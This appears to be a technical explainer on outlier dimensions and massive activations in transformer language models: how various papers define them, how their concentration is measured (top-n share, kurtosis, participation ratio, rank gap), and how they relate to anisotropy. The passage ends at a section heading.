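# Outlier dimensions in transformer activations and their effect on interpretation

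## What are outlier dimensions, and are all very large activations alike?

Outlier dimensions are coordinates of a transformer's internal vectors whose values are far larger than those of the other coordinates on most inputs. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, keep a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each small piece of text they process. Researchers who want to know what a model represents usually compare these vectors, train small classifiers on them, or split them into simpler parts. When a few coordinates account for most of a vector's length, a comparison of two vectors may mostly reflect those few coordinates.

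Several groups came across very large activations while working on different problems. Some were removing parts of a model to see which were unnecessary, and others were trying to store its numbers in fewer bits. Each group wrote its own definition, and these definitions cover different things. Some large values occur in a coordinate that is large at almost every token, while others are single activations that are enormous at one token and ordinary at the next.

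### What the model stores for each token

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and an embedding table gives each token a starting vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe what happens next in Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward block works on each token by itself. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it:

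hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(norm(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is a token's vector before block i, Fᵢ is the computation inside the block, and norm is a rescaling step. The token's vector after a layer is called its hidden representation, or hidden state, and the running sum that forms it is called the residual stream. Since blocks can only add to the stream, a very large number stays in it until a later block adds its negative.

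Attention uses three learned matrices, which turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Many of these computations, called heads, run in parallel. The weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and much of the weight then often goes to a token with little content, such as the first, which is called an attention sink.

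The feed-forward block expands the vector, typically to three or four times its width, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original width. Many papers call a unit of this wider vector a "neuron". Papers on outliers tend to use "neuron", "channel" or "feature" for a dimension, meaning one coordinate of the hidden representation, so an "outlier neuron" is normally an outlier dimension.

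The rescaling step is the normalisation layer. RMSNorm, the version in Llama, divides every coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies the result by a learned weight gⱼ, one for each of the d dimensions:

x̄ⱼ = gⱼ · xⱼ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σ xⱼ²)

LayerNorm, the older version used in BERT and GPT-2, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation, and finally adds a learned bias. In both versions, one huge coordinate enlarges the divisor and so shrinks every other coordinate.

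The norm of a vector is its length, ‖x‖ = √(Σ xⱼ²). The cosine similarity of two vectors is Σ xⱼyⱼ / (‖x‖‖y‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Both formulas sum squares or products of coordinates, so a few large coordinates can outweigh thousands of small ones.

### Dimensions that are large on most tokens

Several later papers reuse a definition from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), a paper on compressing models by running them with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Its 8-bit format covers the range of the data with only the whole numbers from −127 to 127, so one large value stretches the range and many ordinary values round to zero. The paper counts a dimension as an outlier feature if its magnitude reaches 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions.

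The group set one threshold at 6 because keeping every dimension with values of 6 or more in 16-bit form stopped the damage from rounding. They then set the other two thresholds so that exactly one dimension would qualify in their smallest model, with 125 million parameters. The next most common outlier in that model was large in only one layer.

In larger models, the outliers easily met these criteria. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in six dimensions. These values appeared at about 75% of token positions, though the formal rule requires only 6%. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model from 2019. The same dimensions are large at every token position, whatever the input, and their most extreme values occur at the first position.

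The threshold of 6.0 does not carry over well to other models. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) reports that the rule found no outlier dimensions in a set of 6-billion-parameter variants and fully trained models. Lowering the threshold to 4.2 made one dimension qualify in the smallest model, but most variants still had none. A model with no qualifying dimensions may lack outliers, or its activations may just be smaller overall. Counts from two papers are hard to compare unless both used the same rule.

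### Single values of enormous size

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked at individual numbers instead. (Mingjie Sun, the first author, is not the Shangwen Sun of the 2026 work on Llama.) They use "activation" to mean the value of one dimension at one token after one layer. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. They describe this definition as loose. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, later wrote it as a strict test on the largest value: max|h| > 100 and max|h| ≥ 1,000 · median|h|.

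The thresholds of 6 and 100 probably differ partly because the two groups measured activations in different places. Sun and colleagues measured the residual stream, while Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the attention projections and to the first step of the feed-forward block. In models that normalise before each block, most of those inputs have already passed through a normalisation layer, which puts them on a different scale from the residual stream.

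The main example is LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model from 2023 with 4,096 dimensions. Its massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline. An input therefore has four massive activations if it contains a full stop or newline and two if it doesn't, out of roughly 40,000 values for a short sentence. These massive activations appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

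In the other models that Sun and colleagues examined, the dimensions are again few and fixed, but the tokens differ. The group used this difference to sort the models into three classes.

| Tokens with massive activations | Models | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 | 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B |
| First token and first full stop or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B |
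| First token, delimiters, and some words of little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 | 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B |

The classes depend a little on whether a beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker that many tokenisers can add, comes before the text. Sun and colleagues ran their main tests without it. Adding it left the locations of the massive activations unchanged in LLaMA2-7B and 13B, but in Mixtral-8x7B some of them moved onto the marker. The chat versions of the LLaMA2 and Mistral models kept almost the same values in the same places, except that the newline lost its massive activations in Mixtral-8x7B.

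Newer models show the same pattern across layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the largest values in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 jump early, plateau for many layers and fall late. They also note that the affected dimensions rise together in almost fixed proportions.

### Whether the same dimensions are involved

A massive activation is a single number, while an outlier dimension is a column of numbers, one for each token. Sun and colleagues tested whether the two occur in the same dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They identified outlier dimensions using the rule of Dettmers and colleagues, and required a dimension to meet it on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which had massive activations.

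The definitions allow a dimension to have massive activations and also pass the outlier test. The test requires values above 6.0 at 6% of tokens, or about 246 tokens in a sequence of 4,096. LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at only two tokens, so dimension 1415 would also have to exceed 6.0 at a couple of hundred ordinary tokens to pass, which it does not.

In at least one newer model, the same dimension has massive activations on the first token and is unusually large on most other tokens. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by a group centred on the developers of the Qwen models, plots the activations of four recent systems. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, the first token has massive activations in dimensions 1806 and 1423, and dimension 1423 is also unusually large on most other tokens. The paper calls such a dimension a "residual sink", another name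 for an outlier dimension. The clean separation in LLaMA2, seen in two models from 2023, is therefore not a general rule.

The distinction is probably still useful, because some models have outlier dimensions but no massive activations. Qwen3-Next, which has an extra gate in its attention blocks, has a largest activation of only 38.5, well below 100. Yet its dimension 1572 is larger than every other dimension across many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has learned attention sinks built into its design, also has outlier dimensions but no massive activations. DeepSeek-V3 has both. When the group trained its own model with linear attention, which doesn't use softmax, the massive activations disappeared but the outlier dimensions remained.

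This is better evidence of two separate phenomena than the lack of overlap in LLaMA2 is, because a design change can remove one and leave the other. One weakness is that Qiu and colleagues identified the outlier dimensions by average magnitude and by eye, without a numerical threshold, so there is no count to compare with the 10 and the 25.

### Outliers in the normalisation weights

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha et al., 2021) looked for outlier dimensions in the weights of BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018. Weights are fixed after training, while activations change with the input. LayerNorm is the last step of every BERT layer, so its learned scaling factor and bias directly set the size of each output coordinate. The paper flagged a dimension when its scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers.

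BERT-base has 768 dimensions, and the rule flagged two of them, 308 and 381. Dimension 308 has large outputs in most layers, and dimension 381 in layers 7 to 10. In a brief test on WikiText, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values at the flagged dimensions. The outlying weights in BERT therefore coincide with outlier dimensions in the activations. Qiu and colleagues instead group BERT's outliers with massive activations because of their connection with attention to special tokens, but the 95% figure makes that grouping hard to accept.

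The group adjusted the rule for some models, accepting a third of the layers for BERT-large and two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. They found comparable outliers in multilingual BERT, BART, ELECTRA and XLNet. In GPT-2, whose layers do not end in a normalisation step, a similar effect appeared in the last matrix of each layer. The numbers 308 and 381 seem to be an accident of training, since two published copies of BERT-base, one from Google and one from the company Hugging Face, have outliers at different positions and with different signs.

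In a model that normalises before each block, an outlying normalisation weight can be very small instead of very large. Qiu and colleagues trained a model in which dimension 304 is large on nearly all tokens. Most of its RMSNorm weights are close to 1, but the weight for dimension 304 falls as low as 0.004, so the normalisation layer scales the dimension down just before it enters the next block. Outlying weights and massive activations can also occur in the same dimension. Sun and colleagues point out that dimension 2100 of LLaMA2-13B, which has an outlying normalisation weight, is one of the model's two massive dimensions.

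### Outliers that belong to the last layer

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied only the final layer, from which a model makes its prediction. They ran 50,000 text fragments through eight models and marked the top 1% of all absolute values in that layer. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value over the fragments fell within that top 1%. Some values are in the top 1% even in a model without outliers, so the median condition is needed to pick out dimensions that are extreme on at least half of the inputs.

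The number of outlier dimensions at the end of a model ranges from 4 in OPT-13B to 38 in Qwen-14B, in layers of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so a list of outlier dimensions from the middle of a model is a poor guide to those at the end, and vice versa.

Macocco and colleagues also compared their outliers with massive activations. Massive activations occur only at certain tokens or positions, have more extreme values than the outliers, and are most prominent in the middle layers. A model typically has four or fewer. Using an existing criterion for massive activations, the group found none in the last layer of any of their eight models. The last-layer outliers seem to contribute directly to prediction by favouring frequent words.

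### Speech and images

The same concentration appears in a speech model. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski, 2025) examined XLSR-53, a wav2vec2 model trained on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages. The model turns each 1/49 of a second of sound into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The study ran 1,000 Spanish recordings through the model's 24 layers and computed the mean of every dimension. In layer 12, the highest mean was 90, the second highest was 15, and the median across all dimensions was 0.9. In layer 21, the corresponding values were 286, 29 and 0.5.

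According to the study's text, the top dimension is several orders of magnitude larger than the second, but in its table the top dimension is only roughly two to ten times as large across the 24 layers. It is at least 40 times as large as the typical dimension in most layers. These results show that a few dimensions dominate in speech models, but because the values are means over many moments of sound, they don't show whether those dimensions are large nearly all the time or enormous on rare occasions.

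The two kinds are easier to tell apart in vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in large versions of two such models, CLIP and DINOv2. These always appeared in the same dimensions, but the patches varied from picture to picture. A third model, MAE, had no massive activations, but its dimension 927 was uniformly large across tokens, which makes it a clear example of an outlier dimension.

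### Which models researchers have checked, and under which names

Owen and colleagues ran the broadest search for massive activations, covering LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3.2, three generations of Google's Gemma, Mistral, Phi-2 and Phi-4, two Falcon models, OPT, GPT-2, and two versions of OLMo. Only OLMo-2-7B had none when the input began with the beginning-of-sequence token, but Macocco and colleagues counted 24 last-layer outlier dimensions in the larger OLMo-2-13B. Among models from 2025 and 2026, researchers have checked Qwen3 in several sizes, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. Outside researchers need to record a model's activations to run these checks, so the models covered either have public weights or were trained by the research groups themselves.

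These papers use similar terms for different things. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) uses "massive activation features" for whole dimensions. A dimension qualifies if it exceeds five times the median magnitude of its vector at even one token, in any layer, on any input tested. Sun and colleagues require about 1,000 times the median. In three Llama models and Qwen3 1.7B, the looser rule selected between 5 and 10 dimensions, and the largest values ranged from 280 to about 3,900. Some of these dimensions therefore probably have massive activations in the stricter sense, but the looser rule would also include an ordinary outlier dimension whose values never come near 100.

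The term "systematic outlier" is used even less consistently. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to unusual activations, weights and attention scores in LLaMA2-7B. Macocco and colleagues treat it as a synonym for massive activations. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) uses it for nearly the opposite, contrasting systematic outliers with "massive outliers", which affect only a small portion of tokens. Its systematic outliers mostly appear at the attention projections and at the input to the feed-forward block. Its massive outliers appear almost only at the block's final projection, with values above 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers of LLaMA2-7B. These values are in the input to that projection, the wide vector inside the feed-forward block, rather than in the hidden representation, so "neuron" would be the right word there.

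## How is the share of a few dimensions measured?

A threshold such as 6.0 or 100 picks out large values, but it doesn't show how much of the vector they make up. The top-n magnitude share does: it is the fraction of a vector's total magnitude that its n largest coordinates hold. "Magnitude" can mean absolute values or squares, so the share has two forms. If x₍₁₎, x₍₂₎ and so on are the coordinates in order of size, ignoring sign, then:

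absolute share = (|x₍₁₎| + … + |x₍ₙ₎|) / (|x₁| + … + |x_d|)

squared share = (x₍₁₎² + … + x₍ₙ₎²) / (x₁² + … + x_d²)

Both shares equal n/d when all d coordinates are the same size, and both equal 1 when only n coordinates are nonzero. Squaring gives more weight to large coordinates, so the squared share is always at least as large as the other.

The squared form suits questions about length and cosine similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits cosine similarity into one term per coordinate, xⱼyⱼ/(‖x‖‖y‖). When y = x, this term becomes xⱼ²/‖x‖², the coordinate's squared share.

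### The same quantity under different names

"Top-n magnitude share" is a descriptive label for a measure with no standard name or definition. Several groups have computed something similar, and most gave it their own name.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports the most direct measurement. It studies the token that acts as the attention sink in Pythia-410m, an open model whose developers also released copies saved during training. The top three coordinates' share of the squared length of that token's activation vector rose from 0.55 at training step 16,000 to 0.99 at step 143,000.

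Zhang, Li and Li (2026), in *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, call the squared share the "Top-k energy ratio" and by default set k to 10% of the dimensions. They wanted to know whether prompts such as "You are a Math Expert" make a model's internal activity sparser. Their main results use a related score, Hoyer sparsity, which compares the sum of absolute values with the vector's length:

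Hoyer(x) = (√d − Σ|xⱼ| / ‖x‖) / (√d − 1)

The sparsity measure is 0 when all coordinates are equal in size and 1 when only one is non-zero. The prompts typically lowered it by 0.005 to 0.015 in the early and middle layers of three models, so activity became slightly less sparse.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call the squared shares, pᵢ = xᵢ²/‖x‖², an "energy distribution". They summarise it with a "concentration degree", log d + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 0 for a uniform vector and log d for a vector with a single non-zero entry. They report a top share of 0.9998 for LLaMA-3.2-1B. This figure describes coefficients they computed from feed-forward weights, so it isn't comparable to the 0.99 from Pythia, which describes a hidden representation.

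Another version uses the same dimensions for every token. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with systems that describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Describing every token takes a lot of compute, so they tested easily computed signals for choosing tokens. One was "dominant mass", the squared share of a fixed set of dimensions. They chose the set once for each model and dataset, including every dimension whose median magnitude is more than ten times the median across all dimensions.

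A fixed set makes tokens easy to compare because the share always refers to the same coordinates. A top-n share uses each token's n largest coordinates, so it can't be lower than the share of a fixed set of the same size. The median rule favours outlier dimensions over massive activations, so it would leave out dimensions 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B.

Another method fixes the share and counts the coordinates needed to reach it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Meaning Composition in the Human Brain with Composition Scores*, counted how many feed-forward neurons it takes to make up more than half of the total absolute activation. For LLaMA2-7B, the average was about 1,744 of the 11,008 neurons in its feed-forward block. A random Gaussian vector of that width would need about 2,600, so the concentration is modest. The count covers feed-forward neurons, so it does not measure how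 concentrated the hidden representation is.

### Two worked examples

The following calculations are illustrations. They rebuild a typical vector from published summary figures, because the papers don't print every coordinate.

In XLNet, a 2019 language model with 768 dimensions, Timkey and van Schijndel found that dimension 667 of the final layer has a mean of 180.0, while the other dimensions have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. Squaring 180 gives 32,400. The other 767 dimensions add an average of 0.77² + 0.084² ≈ 0.60 each, or about 460 in total. The top-1 squared share is therefore 32,400/32,860, or about 98.6%.

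If the other 767 values follow a normal distribution, their absolute values average about 0.62 and add up to about 474. Dimension 667 then holds 180/(180 + 474), or about 28%, of the total absolute magnitude, although it holds nearly all of the squared magnitude.

The second example is a first token in LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions. Sun and colleagues list 2,622 and 1,547 as the two largest magnitudes in a hidden state whose median is 0.2. Setting the other 4,094 coordinates to 0.2 gives:

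squared: 9,268,093 / (9,268,093 + 164) ≈ 99.998%

absolute: 4,169 / (4,169 + 819) ≈ 84%

The absolute share depends noticeably on the values assumed for the ordinary coordinates. If they followed a normal distribution with the same median magnitude, the absolute share would be about 81%, while the squared share would still exceed 99.99%. The squared share is more sensitive to a third large value than to the ordinary coordinates. The fifth-largest magnitude in that hidden state is 156.9, and if it also belongs to the first token, the top-2 squared share drops to about 99.7%.

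The third and fourth magnitudes, 802 and 477.3, almost certainly belong to the full stop or newline token, since this model has massive activations in only two dimensions. If every other dimension is again assumed to have magnitude 0.2, the top-2 share at that token is about 99.98% using squares and 61% using absolute values. The squared shares at the two tokens are nearly equal, although the largest value at the first is more than three times the largest at the second.

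### What chance alone would give

Some coordinate is always the largest, so its share has to be compared with a baseline. A natural baseline is a vector of independent Gaussian values, which resembles a direction chosen at random. Among 4,096 such values, the largest in magnitude is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from zero. It accounts for a little over 0.3% of the sum of squares and about 0.1% of the sum of absolute values, so the shares in the two worked examples are far larger than chance would produce.

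The baseline depends on the width of the vector and on n. In a Gaussian vector with 768 values, the largest holds about 1.4% of the squared total. The top 10% of coordinates in a wide Gaussian vector hold about 44%, so an energy ratio of 0.44 with Zhang and colleagues' default setting would not be evidence of outliers.

### Choices that change the answer

The order of averaging can matter even more than the choice between absolute values and squares. As another illustration, suppose a sequence of 4,096 tokens in LLaMA2-7B has the vector above at the first token and 0.2 for every other value, ignoring the full stop or newline. Computing the squared share of dimensions 1415 and 2533 at each token and then averaging the shares gives about 0.07%. Adding up the squares over all tokens before computing the share gives about 93%.

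Both figures are correct. The low one describes a typical token, while the high one describes the share of the sequence's total squared magnitude, nearly all of which comes from a single token. A plot of mean absolute values would give yet another impression, since dimension 1415 would average only 0.84.

Averaging signed values causes another problem, because positive and negative values cancel. If each ordinary dimension of XLNet has a mean of −0.084, the absolute share of dimension 667 in the vector of means is about 74%, compared with 28% for a typical token. Averaging removes the variation in the other 767 dimensions, so the outlier's share appears larger than it is in any actual vector.

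Researchers should decide explicitly whether to include the first token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in Llama-3-8B they rise gradually to only 30 to 40 in the final layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, however, found massive activations in Llama-3-8B. The results may differ because the lower figures come from words inside sentences and leave out the special marker at the start of the input. McClendon and colleagues take the token with the largest activations as the sink, regardless of its position, because in their models it is not always the first.

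The measured share also depends on the layer. In Qwen3 8B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that the massive activations appear at block 14 of 72 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Someone who measures only the final output will therefore find none.

The share can also depend on whether it is measured before or after normalisation. Dividing by the root mean square leaves both kinds of share unchanged, but the learned weights can change them. If a dimension with 98.6% of the squared magnitude had the normalisation weight of 0.004 from the earlier example, and all the others had a weight of 1, its share would fall to about 0.1%. The difference in weights is less extreme in a model with 51 million parameters that McClendon and colleagues trained. At the layer where its massive activation is largest, that dimension has a weight of 0.69,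 compared with a median of about 1.25 for the bulk of dimensions. A measurement of the residual stream is therefore a poor guide to what the next block receives. In LayerNorm, the mean subtraction and the bias can change the share further.

### Four other measures of concentration

The max-to-median ratio divides the largest magnitude in a vector by the median magnitude. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. The participation ratio estimates how many coordinates carry the squared magnitude, and the rank gap measures how clearly the leading values stand apart from the rest. For one vector, leaving out the subtraction of the mean:

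kurtosis = d · Σxⱼ⁴ / (Σxⱼ²)²

participation ratio = (Σxⱼ²)² / Σxⱼ⁴

The rank gap is the largest ratio between neighbouring values in the sorted list of magnitudes. McClendon and colleagues call it "isolation" and look for it among the top 15. The table shows all the measures for a random vector and for the two illustrations, assuming that XLNet's ordinary values are Gaussian.

| Measure | Gaussian vector, 4,096 values | XLNet final layer, 768 values | LLaMA2-7B first token, 4,096 values |
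|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 squared share | just over 0.3% | 98.6% | 74% |
| Max-to-median ratio | about 5.5 | about 350 | about 13,000 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | about 750 | about 2,500 |
| Participation ratio | about 1,365 | 1.03 | 1.6 |
| Largest rank gap | close to 1 | about 70 | about 10 or more |

XLNet is more concentrated than LLaMA2-7B by top-1 share and participation ratio, but less concentrated by max-to-median ratio and kurtosis. The rankings differ mainly because LLaMA2-7B splits its magnitude between two coordinates, has a far lower median relative to its largest value, and is wider.

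#### Max-to-median ratio

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues divide the largest absolute value in each input's activation vector by the median absolute value, and usually average the resulting ratios across inputs. The ratio stays the same when the whole vector is multiplied by a constant, so it is convenient for comparing layers of different scale. However, it can be the same whether one coordinate is enormous or twenty are, and it doesn't account for the vector's width. If one coordinate is 100 times the median and the rest are Gaussian, that coordinate holds about 53% of the squared magnitude in a vector of 4,096 values but about 86% in a vector of 768.

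The ratio can also rise while the largest value falls, so a rising ratio alone doesn't show that the activation is growing. If the largest value drops from 200 to 160 and the median drops from 1.0 to 0.5, the ratio rises from 200 to 320. McClendon and colleagues saw this in layer 5 of their 51-million-parameter model. The massive activation peaked near training step 20,000 and then declined, but the ratio kept rising to about 400 because the median fell faster.

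#### Kurtosis

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) used kurtosis because it needs no threshold. They treated the coordinates of one token's vector as samples from a distribution, computed their kurtosis, and averaged over many tokens. In a model with no privileged coordinates, each feature would point in a random direction, so the coordinates would look Gaussian and the kurtosis would be 3. The kurtosis in their 200-million-parameter model was far above 3.

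He and colleagues use "kurtosis" for a different calculation. They first take each dimension's root mean square over all inputs, then apply the formula to those d numbers. The result ranges from 1, when all dimensions are equally active, to d, when only one is active. Random Gaussian activations score about 1 on this version and 3 on the per-token version. Some software also subtracts 3 and reports "excess" kurtosis, so a kurtosis value is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

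Kurtosis is also hard to compare between models of different widths. *From Attention to Activation* models a hidden state as one large coordinate plus Gaussian noise, and shows that kurtosis grows with the number of dimensions, d. As the large coordinate comes to dominate, the kurtosis approaches d. A vector completely dominated by one coordinate therefore has a kurtosis of about 768 in a model with 768 dimensions and about 4,096 in a model with 4,096. Dividing the kurtosis by d makes the limit 1 at every width.

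#### Participation ratio

The participation ratio equals d divided by the kurtosis. A value of 1.6 means that the squared magnitude is about as concentrated as if 1.6 equal coordinates held all of it. The ratio doesn't show which coordinates are largest, or whether they stay the same from token to token.

Many papers use the name "participation ratio" for a different quantity, calculated from variances along principal axes instead of squared coordinates. Principal axes are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They need not line up with coordinates, so this ratio doesn't count large coordinates. *In Machina N400* (2025) uses it to compare sentences that contain a semantic violation with well-formed ones. The violations raised the ratio in the lower layers and reduced it from around layer 12 onwards. The paper interprets the reduction as variance concentrating along fewer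 principal axes.

The two versions can give very different results. A dimension fixed at 180 for every token would dominate each vector but have no variance, so it would contribute nothing to the principal-axis version. In practice, the two kinds of concentration often occur together. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that in models with large middle-layer activations, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance at those depths, while it took hundreds in models whose activations grew gradually.

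#### Rank gap

The rank gap shows whether the top values form a separate group or are the upper end of a smooth distribution, which a high ratio or kurtosis doesn't show. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that the max-to-median ratio had largely settled by about step 10,000, but the rank gap kept growing and reached about 17 by the end of training. The leading dimensions therefore became large early but separated clearly from the rest only later.

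The gap does not measure a share of the total. A vector can have a large gap but a modest share, or a share near 100% with no clear gap if its ranked values fall steeply. The gap also depends on whether values are ranked within one token or across several. In the hidden state of LLaMA2-7B above, the largest gap among the top five values is only about 3, because the list places values from two tokens next to each other. Within the first token alone, the gap should be about 10 or more.

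#### Directions that are not coordinates

Top-n share, kurtosis, rank gap and the coordinate version of the participation ratio all depend on the choice of axes. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to their model's activations, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3. Rotation doesn't change the lengths of vectors or the cosine similarities between them, so a single direction can dominate every comparison of vectors even when no single coordinate looks unusual.

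They also trained a model that applied a fixed rotation whenever it read from or wrote to the residual stream. The residual stream had a kurtosis of 3, so a search for outlier dimensions there would have found nothing. But after undoing the rotation, they found tails about as heavy as in an ordinary model. Rotation doesn't change average cosine similarity, the usual measure of anisotropy, although that measure can't identify the dimensions responsible.

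### A measuring procedure

No single number covers all of this, but a short routine covers most of it.

1. Run the model on several thousand tokens of ordinary text and save the residual stream after every layer, before normalisation. If the tool under study reads normalised vectors, save those too.
2. At each token, sort the coordinates by magnitude and compute both the absolute and the squared share for several values of n, such as 1, 3 and 10.
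3. Keep the first token, the delimiters and the remaining tokens in separate groups. Give the median and the range of each group, since one average can hide a massive activation.
4. Record which dimensions reach the top n and at what fraction of tokens, which helps to tell outlier dimensions from massive activations.
5. Compare each share with that of a Gaussian vector of the same width and the same n.
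6. Check for a dominant direction that isn't a coordinate by computing principal components without first subtracting the mean, so that a large constant value still counts.

Researchers reporting the result should state the model, its width, the layer, the point of measurement, and whether the input began with a special token. They should also state n, whether the sums use absolute or squared values, and whether the dimensions were fixed in advance or chosen separately for each token. Any ratio should be reported with the largest value and the median used to calculate it.

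## Do outlier dimensions explain anisotropy?

A model's representations are anisotropic when they point in some directions far more than others. The usual measure comes from Kawin Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), which studied BERT, GPT-2 and the older ELMo. The paper defines a layer's anisotropy as the expected cosine similarity of two randomly chosen tokens, which would be about 0 if the vectors pointed equally in all directions. In the last layer of GPT-2, it was close to 1, so even unrelated words had almost perfectly similar vectors.

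Researchers often picture anisotropic activation vectors as a narrow cone starting at the origin. A single very large coordinate with the same sign on every token would produce such a cone, although the picture suggests that every dimension contributes a little.

### Splitting the average by dimension

Timkey and van Schijndel tested these two explanations in 2021, using their split of cosine similarity into one term per dimension. Averaging the term for dimension j over n random pairs gives that dimension's contribution to the anisotropy:

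Cⱼ = (1/n) Σ xⱼyⱼ / (‖x‖‖y‖)

The contributions Cⱼ add up to the average cosine similarity A, so dimension j's share is Cⱼ/A. If all shares were about equal, anisotropy would be a property of the whole space.

One more step shows which dimensions can have a large share. Let uⱼ = xⱼ/‖x‖ be coordinate j after scaling the vector to length 1. The two tokens in a pair are independent, so the expected product of their coordinates is the product of the expected values:

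expected Cⱼ = (mean of uⱼ)²

expected A = Σ (mean of uⱼ)² = ‖mean of u‖²

A dimension therefore contributes a lot only if it is large and usually has the same sign.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 12 layers, an embedding layer and 768 dimensions. They ran 85,000 tokens from random English Wikipedia articles through each model in sequences of 128, then sampled 500,000 pairs. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, here with 300 dimensions. The table shows the most anisotropic layer of each transformer.

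| Model | Layer | Average cosine similarity | Share of the top dimension | Share of the next two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 20.9% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.5% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 28.2% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Word2Vec | – | 0.130 | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| GloVe | – | 0.104 | 10.5% | 19.1% |

In layer 10 of XLNet, one dimension accounted for 99.0% of the cosine similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most, the average similarity fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. They concluded that anisotropy results from cosine similarity's sensitivity to a few outlier dimensions and is not a global property of the space.

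The conclusion is convincing for the upper layers of these four models, but less so for GPT-2's lower layers. In layers 1 to 10, the top three dimensions contribute between 64% and 79% of the similarity, so a substantial part comes from other dimensions. In the embedding layer, the average similarity is 0.484, but no dimension contributes more than 5.4% of it. Removing five dimensions of that size would reduce the similarity by about a quarter, to roughly 0.36. The reported upper limit of 0.25 therefore probably doesn't include the embedding layer.

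Multilingual BERT is a clearer exception. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) compared sentences by averaging the token vectors in each one. In the last layer of XLM-R, random sentences had an average similarity of 0.99, and dimension 588 alone contributed 0.89 of it. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, the average was 0.61, and no dimension contributed more than 0.03. The seven dimensions that met the paper's outlier rule contributed about 0.10 in total, so most of the similarity came from many modest but consistent values.

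In layer 8 of the same multilingual BERT, measured on another set of sentences, two dimensions contributed 0.55 of a total anisotropy of 0.73. Anisotropy can therefore come mostly from outliers in one layer of a model and mostly from ordinary dimensions in another.

Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions necessarily raise anisotropy, but that anisotropy can also arise without them. The first claim is true only of outlier dimensions whose values mostly have the same sign.

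### What average cosine similarity misses

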